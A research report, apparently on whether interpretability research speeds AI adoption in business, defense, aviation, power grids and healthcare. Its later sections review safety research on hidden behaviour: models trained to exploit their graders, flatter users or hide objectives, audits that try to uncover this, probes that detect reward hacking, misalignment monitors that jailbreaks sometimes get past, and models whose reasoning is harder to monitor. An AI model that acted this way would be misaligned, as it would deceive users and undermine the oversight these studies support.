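The Eurostat figure comes from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce. Legal uncertainty came next at 54 percent, and only 18 percent thought AI would not be useful. Larger companies have similar concerns. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that companies with more than 250 employees most often cited lack of expertise, then privacy, then unclear legal consequences. Far fewer cited cost.

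Opacity may be behind some of these answers. An architecture practice told DSIT's interviewers that it did not know who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. In a survey, that practice might choose "unclear regulation" even though its difficulty is partly that it can't tell when the tool is wrong. People also report only the reasons they are aware of and willing to admit, and a company that has never tried AI for a dangerous task has not discovered what would stop it. DSIT left out public administration, defense and health. The surveys are therefore good evidence that opacity is not the main barrier for ordinary businesses, but weak evidence about what limits AI adoption in weapons or power stations.

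US agencies also complain mostly about staffing, costs and rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, studied 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials describe trouble finding data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals and understanding what AI will cost. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO it had difficulty complying with federal policy, buying generative AI tools, hiring staff and protecting sensitive data. An agency without the experts to judge a contractor's bid would also struggle to judge a report on a model's internals, so interpretability research might not help it much until it hires those experts.

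### How the Pentagon tests and authorizes AI

A new military system can face up to four kinds of review, depending on what it does:

1. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets its specifications.
2. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. A major weapon generally cannot go into full production until this is complete, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the work.
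3. Before software runs on a military network, an official has to grant an authorization to operate, which means accepting the security risks that remain.
4. Military lawyers review new weapons for compliance with the law of war.

An office chatbot mainly needs the authorization to operate. The four reviews generally don't require anyone to explain how a neural network computes its answers.

A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 sets extra rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Developers must show through realistic testing that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request instructions. Senior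 officials review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in an emergency.

Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, relevant staff should also have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, but officials can interpret that loosely. The testing requirement is a stronger reason to use interpretability, because testers cannot try every tactic an enemy might invent. If they had evidence that a targeting model relies on a vehicle's shape rather than the desert behind it, they could better predict how it will perform in a forest.

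The Pentagon has been cutting the staff who would use such evidence. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that cuts ordered in May 2025 had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee 173 weapon programs. Remaining staff had taken on more programs, some outside their expertise, and told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The cuts may speed up deliveries, but not by improving anyone's understanding of the weapons.

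### Responsible AI as an earlier trial of the argument

The Pentagon expected its 2022 Responsible AI strategy to speed adoption by increasing trust and accuracy, which would overcome hesitancy, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit. The strategy relied on testing, monitoring, training and oversight much more than on research into models' internals. The Trump administration kept the strategy. Its AI Action Plan recommends refining the Responsible AI frameworks further, as Breaking Defense noted in *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’*.

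The work then fell behind. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office responsible had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that 29 of the strategy's 64 lines of work were unfinished in April, and that its coordinating council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

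GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included weapons for target recognition (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). For four projects, respondents said none of the requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. For three, they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. GAO cautions that ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI and probably had more.

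If the Pentagon had needed this work to overcome hesitancy, neglecting it should have slowed adoption. The opposite happened, at least with chatbots.

### How quickly frontier models spread

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a secure platform that began with Google's Gemini. The platform had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million six months later (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By September, more than two million people were using it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two-thirds of the three million military and civilian staff with access.

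Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, but the later weekly figure makes that seem unlikely. Login counts are also a weak measure of how much people depend on a system. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) gives a number that may be closer to regular reliance, and it is still large for a platform less than a year old.

GenAI.mil was already approaching 1.5 million users when DARPA launched AI Forge to close what it calls a "mission-ready AI gap," so breakthroughs from AI Forge cannot have caused that growth. Officials may have decided that drafting memos and summarizing documents did not require a breakthrough.

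ChatGPT took longer to arrive. OpenAI announced on February 9 that it was coming (OpenAI, 2026, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*), and in June the company expected a launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It went live on August 31, alongside xAI's Grok. Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*) describes "months of security testing" before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work. The delay of almost seven months was long enough to matter to a department that wanted to move fast, but no public evidence suggests that anyone was waiting for an explanation of the model's internals.

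The military has also used AI in combat. Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) refers to confirmed use in at least two operations, in Venezuela and Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported that forces used Anthropic's Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Public accounts do not establish how much the AI's output influenced any decision to use force. Sorting intelligence for an analyst who can check it is much less demanding than choosing a target, so these operations don't show that commanders trust frontier models with lethal decisions.

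A dispute over terms of use disrupted adoption more visibly than the opacity of AI models did. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy calling for an "AI first" force and for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In response, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump told agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court.

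Reliability was part of this dispute, but the seller was holding back while the buyer wanted fewer limits, the reverse of their roles in the Action Plan. Amodei argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Better evidence about how the models fail might have narrowed that disagreement, but it would not have helped settle the one about surveillance.

The Pentagon's fast adoption of AI does not prove that the AI is safe. Officials may have examined the risks and found them small, accepted them because they feared falling behind China, or missed them. A good test might leave the department better off while reducing its deployments, as with the organizations in the earlier decision example that already deploy without a test. For much of what the Pentagon already does with chatbots, interpretability research may therefore be worth funding for reasons other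 than faster adoption.

### Aircraft software and the limits of testing

Aviation regulators have the opposite attitude to untested risk. They expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, usually taken to mean less than one in a billion flight hours. Suppose engineers tried to demonstrate this by testing alone. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

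P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To be 95 percent confident that software fails less than once per billion hours on average, testers need a test that software failing at that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. That requires about 3 billion hours of testing, or roughly 342,000 years, without a single failure. A thousand simulators running day and night would take 342 years, and a significant change to the software could mean starting again.

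Regulators therefore also look at how developers built the software. For the most critical programs, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. They also show that their tests exercise every decision in the code. Neither check serves its purpose for a neural network. The network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a few inputs can exercise nearly all of it without revealing much about what the network has learned. The learning is in the weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "turn away from the other aircraft."

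Certifiers in these sectors need evidence that behavioral tests can't supply, and examining the network can sometimes provide it. Developers of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft, explored replacing a two-gigabyte table of advice with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used the networks' weights to prove that some of the networks obeyed particular safety rules for every input in a given range, including untested ones. They also found an input for which one network broke a desired rule, so the method could give a certifier grounds to approve a system or to reject it.

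Each of those networks had only 300 neurons, and the rules were easy to state in numbers. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody has written a complete mathematical definition of good advice to a pilot. The proofs also show what a network will do but not why, so they count as interpretability only in a broad sense.

Explanations have a more direct role in 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which asks developers of machine-learning systems to provide explanations for engineers and accident investigators, and separate ones for the people using the system in flight. This is unusually close to what advocates of the adoption argument describe, where a certifier asks for understanding as part of the case for approval. The agency also asks for evidence about the training data, the learning process and the system's performance.

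Developers can also avoid the problem by having a simpler, conventional program monitor the aircraft and take over if the network is about to break a limit. The developer must certify the monitor and the backup to the highest standard, but the network can meet a lower one. This works when the limits are easy to define, such as a minimum altitude, and a safe alternative is always available. It works less well when the network's job is to recognize an obstacle that the monitor cannot detect.

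### Checking an AI that helps run the power grid

Grid operators can check many AI recommendations more easily, because the physics of electricity is well known. Suppose two identical lines connect a power station to a city, and each can safely carry 500 megawatts. An AI system proposes sending 800 megawatts. Each line would carry 400, which is within its limit, but if a storm brought down one line, the other would have to carry all 800 and would overload. Operators normally have to plan for the loss of any single major component, and their existing software recalculates the flows with each one removed. It would reject this plan, and the operators could safely send at most 500 megawatts.

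An AI that only makes suggestions can be useful on the grid even if nobody knows why it proposed 800, as long as the check is sound and there is time to run it. It may be held back by the difficulty of getting good data out of old equipment, or of connecting new software without creating a way in for attackers.

Automatic control during a grid disturbance is harder. Protective equipment has to react in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to approve each action, and large blackouts are too rare to provide much of a track record. Engineers can simulate them, but a neural network may have learned to exploit a quirk in the simulator. Interpretability could reveal this before a real emergency. A hard limit on what the neural network can switch off might be enough without interpretability, and most grid engineers could explain such a limit to a regulator.

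### Where the argument fits

The adoption argument fits best where a system has to act without a human check, mistakes are irreversible, and an approver demands more assurance than testing can give. Learned flight control meets all three conditions, and fast automatic grid control comes close. Fully autonomous weapons should also qualify, but only if the Pentagon enforces its own testing requirements. If officials waive them or lack the staff to apply them, approval won't depend on the evidence that interpretability could supply.

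The adoption case for interpretability research fits GenAI.mil and most business software poorly, because people there either adopted AI quickly or held back for lack of skills or an obvious use. It fits finance somewhat better. Opacity is a common complaint in finance, but it has not stopped most firms from using AI, and the strongest evidence that opacity keeps AI out of important work is a small difference that could have other causes.

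Testing DARPA's hypothesis would require records that could also improve this evidence at little expense. They would show how many systems were waiting for a better explanation and how many were waiting for a security review, a contract or someone qualified to read the paperwork.

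## How well current interpretability methods meet deployers' needs

The adoption argument fits best where someone has to approve a system that nobody can test in every condition it will meet. That person might want to know what information a model holds, whether the information affects its answers, or how the model will behave in a case nobody has tried. The Action Plan's argument depends mostly on the last of these. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical standard for such evidence. It defines a finding as actionable if it leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose other than interpretability itself. Under its checklist, researchers should carry out the proposed action on large models and realistic data, and show that it beats ordinary methods such as prompting or further training. Much of the field falls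 short of this standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Probes, the classifiers that researchers used to look for truth in Llama, take very little compute to run. Applying one at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly eight billion for the model itself, so a deployer could check everything the model reads and writes. A probe can show only that the model's activity resembles its activity on examples that someone labeled, say, "harmful request." *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a variant that first gives the model a description of the monitoring task and then probes the resulting activations.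 Both methods require someone to know what to look for and collect examples of it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid the need for labeled examples. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarizes: a model has more features, or concepts, than its activations have dimensions, so the features have to overlap. An SAE separates them in four steps:

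1. It multiplies the list of activations, h, by a matrix and sets negative results to zero. This gives a much longer list, f, whose entries are the strengths of individual features.
2. It rebuilds an approximation of the activations, ĥ, by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength.
3. Training adjusts both steps over a very large number of activations to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its weight.
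4. A person or another language model reads the texts on which each feature is strongest and gives the feature a name.

Suppose the activations have only two values and the SAE has learned three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3A + 4B, with a total strength of 7, and 5C, with a total strength of 5. The SAE is penalized for total strength, so it favors 5C. If the model was using A and B, the SAE has identified the wrong concept. A deployer should therefore treat a named feature as a hypothesis to test.

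In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a task deployers need, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Plain probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from their training data. A probe limited to the single best SAE feature did not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse than the plain probe on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Plain probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructed activations than on the originals, so the SAE had probably discarded useful information. The team then made SAEs a lower priority.

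This was a hard test for SAEs because examples of harmful requests are easy to find. SAEs should be more useful when an investigator doesn't know what is wrong with a model, as is usual in an audit.

### Circuits and the grading of explanations

Circuit researchers look for the components that produce a behavior and try to work out what each one does. They use activation patching, the method of swapping activations that Marks and Tegmark applied to Chicago and Toronto. A well-known example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to," which GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, completes with "Mary." A researcher proceeds as follows:

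1. Run the model on the sentence, and again on a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John."
2. Rerun the original, but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the second version.
3. If the probability of "Mary" drops, conclude that this head matters here.
4. Repeat for the other heads, then study what the important ones read from the sentence and add to the computation.

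Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, list 18 of the model's 144 heads as part of this circuit, in six groups with different functions. In larger models, circuits quickly become unmanageable. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains that a single feature usually combines extremely many neurons. Researchers can instead trace the circuit through a transcoder, a wider layer with few active units that is trained to imitate one of the model's own layers. They then have to check that the transcoder behaves like the original layer.

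Patching supports a stronger claim than a probe does, because it shows that changing a component changed the model's answer. That claim covers only prompts like those the researchers tried. Earlier researchers had labeled one attention head in a small model a "previous-token head," meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases, so an engineer who relied on the label would have been wrong more often than right.

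Analyzing circuits by hand is slow, so Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent to do it and gave it the components of six published circuits. Another model graded how well the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but the grades were unreliable. Some published explanations were incomplete or wrong, so a correct explanation could get a low grade. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, also showed signs of having memorized at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. An agent that designed its own experiments did about as well as a model that read a fixed set of results once.

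Haklay and colleagues propose a different test, which checks whether components with the same description can replace each other. This matters for DARPA's challenge on automated explanations because a team could score well on well-known older circuits by recalling published work, while a new frontier model has no published explanations to recall or check against.

Researchers can also change a model's behavior by intervening on its internals. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did. A deployer who only wants to change a model's behavior should probably try prompting or further training first.

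### Turning activations into text

An approver would find sentences easier to use than lists of features or heads. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into sentences. Engineers start with two extra copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Nobody has to supply a correct description, which matters because nobody knows what it would be.

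This method's weakness is that training rewards descriptions for being useful to the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, note that a verbalizer could do well by repeating the text the model has just read. A verbalizer can also invent details, as in one of Anthropic's examples, where a description wrongly attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the text. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continued, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also contained more unsupported details.

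Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by having another model reward true statements and penalize false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. This fix also works only for claims that someone can check against the text. A claim that the model suspects a trap is much harder to check, and it is the sort an approver would most want to rely on. Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for confirmation from other methods. A deployer could reasonably use the descriptions the same way, as grounds for an investigation.

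The amount of computation required also limits the method. If each description takes 200 tokens, describing every activation at one layer of a 10,000-token transcript means generating two million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging activations over a stretch of text. Averaging helped to reveal that a model internally represented a result as made up, because the signal lasted for the whole invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because that signal was strong only at the start of the model's reply.

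The descriptions do contain information that a model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and did far better than Qwen did with either source. An agency checking a small model may therefore do better to ask a larger model the same question, though it can't do this when checking the most capable model available.

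### Searching for planted behavior

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether auditors could find a problem in a model without being told what it was. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in its training by exploiting the grader's supposed flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Three of the four teams that investigated the model had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and failed to find it.

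This is the field's most encouraging result for someone deciding whether to trust a model, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from examining the model's internals and how much from reading its training data. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behavior back to that data. In 2026 its researchers repeated the exercise on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, with AI agents as the auditors. Without the training data, agents that could read text translations of the model's activations found the objective 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for agents without the translations, even when they had other interpretability tools.

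That is a large relative improvement, but a 15 percent success rate would not persuade a cautious buyer. In the earlier example, organizations refused to deploy because the chance of a hidden defect appeared to be 8 percent and they could accept at most 4.8 percent. A test that caught 15 percent of defects and never flagged a sound system would lower the chance only to 6.9 percent. Auditors could run the test many times, but they would then need a way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

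In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison with simpler methods. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and not to admit it when asked. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, with one extra tool at a time, and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

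With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. It used a second model to write many different text openings, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. The next two best tools, at 53.2 and 51.6 percent, also worked only with text. Trying to push the models' activations toward honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent.

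Tools that used the models' internals helped most on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On these models, chat alone succeeded 40.2 percent of the time, five internal tools averaged 46.9 percent, and the best text-based tool reached 86.6 percent. The internal tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

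The agent may be partly responsible for these results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence that the agent didn't use, couldn't separate from noise or couldn't turn into a good guess. A stronger agent might do better. For now, though, an agency with a fixed audit budget would get more from better questioning than from these internal tools, at least for planted behaviors of this kind.

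### Predicting what a model will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran the closest available test of the Action Plan's premise that understanding improves prediction, using behavior that nobody had planted. In one case Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained a piece of code and in 26 of 30 tries gave the wrong range for a function that generates random numbers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b," the model made the mistake only once in 30 tries, so the old names had apparently caused the error.

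The researchers turned many such cases into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 was given a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the edit would change a particular behavior. An edit counted as changing the behavior if the behavior's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15 points. Some predictors could also use SAEs, text translations or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

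None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation, for either of the two main models. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool. The tools usually picked up the part of the prompt that mattered and the behavior, but not the connection between them. Among edits that changed the behavior, the text translations stated a cause and its effect in only 0.6 percent of cases. These results are compatible with Chen's finding that descriptions become more predictive with training, because a description can improve without adding information that isn't already in the conversation.

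Karvonen and colleagues also suggest why tools that help in some auditing exercises fail here. Planting a behavior through narrow training often leaves a concept in the model's activations that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word, which an auditor can look for. When a model makes an ordinary mistake, the cause is already in the prompt, and the hard part is recognizing it as the cause.

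The test was limited because predictors could read activations but not change them, which would have come close to running the experiment. This excluded patching, the method best suited to questions about causes. Some outcomes may also have been impossible to predict. Anyone with access to a model can try the edit and see what happens, so the result matters mainly as a warning about questions nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

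Training models to predict the effects of edits on their own behavior worked better. The models improved even on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data, and they roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the conversation. A different model trained on the same data did just as well, so the improvement seems to have come from the examples rather than from any access to a model's own internal state.

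Present methods therefore can't make the predictions that the Action Plan calls for. An officer who needs to know how a language model will respond to a new enemy tactic will learn more from a good simulation than from a description of the model's activations. When no simulation is possible, there is little evidence that reading activations can predict the response instead. The proofs about small collision-avoidance networks are a partial exception, but they don't extend to language models.

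### Whether full explanation was the wrong goal

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott predicted such problems for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model through its individual neurons and circuits. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behavior of a model whose weights can take up terabytes to a paragraph that a person can grasp. An explanation that short would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

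Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's record, from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. The components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent" and want funders to scale the work down.

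Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is a serious problem for the Action Plan, because war consists largely of unusual cases. Their argument from size is weaker, because a deployer seldom needs a complete explanation, and a probe that detects harmful requests can fit in 4,096 numbers. They favor a different way of studying a model's internals, representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he has a stake in the comparison. DARPA defines interpretability broadly enough to fund either approach.

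Defenders of the more ambitious work reply that practical methods may stop working without warning. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that many of these methods will certainly break at some point, and that deeper understanding would show which ones work for the right reasons. It also argues that researchers can measure progress toward full understanding without defining it exactly. These are good reasons for a government to fund long-term research, but they don't give an agency anything it can use now.

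Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, disputes this pessimism in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. In one old image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, raised the share that did to 99 to 100 percent. If the same holds for language models, researchers could study neurons directly and would have less need for SAEs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his employer sells interpretability tools. Even if every neuron made sense, engineers would still need to know how billions of weights combine them in a new situation to predict what the model would do.

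Anthropic's own experience partly supports the critics. Lindsey reports in the December 2026 update on his team's priorities that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that do this translation, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

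### Debugging and monitoring

A developer looking for the cause of a fault can use an unreliable tool, because a wrong lead only wastes time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Text translations helped Anthropic's researchers trace this to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The researchers could then confirm this by inspecting the data.

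Simpler methods may do some of this work too. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which text translations had suggested a cause, including this one, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behavior. Their own method of editing prompts costs about $1 to $2 per investigation. Guessing after the fact is easier than choosing among many plausible causes during an investigation, so the translations may still have saved time, but Orgad and colleagues' standard would require evidence that they did.

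Monitoring is the most widespread use of interpretability. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews suspicious activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, OpenAI's classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it generates.

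Developers put probes first because they reduce how much traffic a slower, more expensive reviewer has to read. Suppose 100 out of a million exchanges are dangerous, and a probe catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The reviewer then reads 10,094 exchanges, about 1 percent of the traffic. Fewer than 1 in 100 of these are dangerous, so the probe's flags would be useless as final verdicts. The reviewer never sees the five dangerous exchanges that the probe misses.

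*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built similar systems to guard against misuse. Anthropic's system did well when testers tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind focused on preventing cyberattacks, and existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1 percent of the time against every method it tried. Neither system was designed to catch a model that is itself trying to avoid detection. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can also detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to score well on a task, while it is happening. This would help anyone who relies on AI agents, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result.

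Reading a model's text has been a strong alternative to all these methods, but it may become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, internal tools could become the better choice even if they don't improve. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute similarly warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade and that the limits of many new ones are poorly understood.

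Developers get most of these benefits directly, because they hold the weights. Orgad and colleagues list access to the weights as one of the main barriers to practical use, along with the expertise needed to use the tools. A hospital or an Army unit that buys access to a closed model has to rely on the developer's monitors and on what the developer chooses to disclose about how often those monitors fail.

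## When interpretability findings count against deployment

A hospital that learns how a model works may decide not to use it. This happened in a pneumonia research project in the 1990s, and in 2020 researchers gave hospitals similar reasons to reject COVID-19 models. In both cases the models had done well on standard tests. Developers of frontier models now examine the internals of some models before release, but no published interpretability finding appears to have stopped a release.

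### The asthma rule

The pneumonia project aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

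The researchers were also testing a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. According to Caruana's later account in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), the team asked the project's doctors about this. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

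Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test patients had also received intensive care. Suppose 5 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 percent would die at home. A model that predicts 5 percent looks right on the test data, but a hospital that relied on it to send these patients home would quadruple their deaths. Correcting the model to predict 20 percent would lower its test score.

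Nobody found the rule inside the neural network, but the researchers assumed it was there because the network had learned from the same data. They knew several ways to fix that one problem, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might rate them as safe to send home. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma. The decision was cautious, but logistic regression was less accurate, so it would put more patients in the wrong group.

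Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which has 14,199 patients, with a model that is both accurate and readable:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a graph that converts one fact about the patient, such as age, into a score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10 percent predicted chance of death. If the asthma graph subtracted 0.3 from that total, the prediction would fall to 7.6 percent. If a doctor redrew the graph to add 0.3 instead, the prediction would rise to 13 percent.

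This model learned the asthma pattern again, and the researchers could see it and remove it. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower risk, probably for similar reasons. The original project had missed both patterns. The hospitals had also recorded normal heart rates as zero, so the data contained no patients with rates between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered a true rate of 80, the model would be making a prediction from a value absent from its training data.

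The readable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods. The finding that kept neural networks out of a trial contributed to this model, which doctors could check and correct. That supports the adoption argument, although the process took about twenty years.

### COVID-19 models that relied on image markers

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the methods of recent papers that had reported high accuracy, and then examined the networks themselves. The training data included 408 images of infected patients, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. A network could therefore score well by learning to tell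 where an image came from.

It could also pass a test on new images from the same two sources. When the researchers tried the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images had a similar drop when tested on images from the original two sources, even though the Spanish images all came from one region.

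This ordinary test on outside data showed that something was wrong, and explanation methods helped identify the problem. Saliency maps often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Because such maps can mislead, DeGrave and colleagues checked them by editing the X-rays. Swapping the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's image shifted the networks' predictions significantly more than swapping random patches did. Moving the collarbone area to the top of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks were using the patient's position.

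The explanations also revealed a problem that the outside test could not. Patients' positions differed in a similar way in both collections, so a network that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy in Spain without detecting disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, and they recommended that hospitals require explanations before using such models. Their evidence supports adding explanations to outside testing rather than replacing it, since the outside test gave the first warning.

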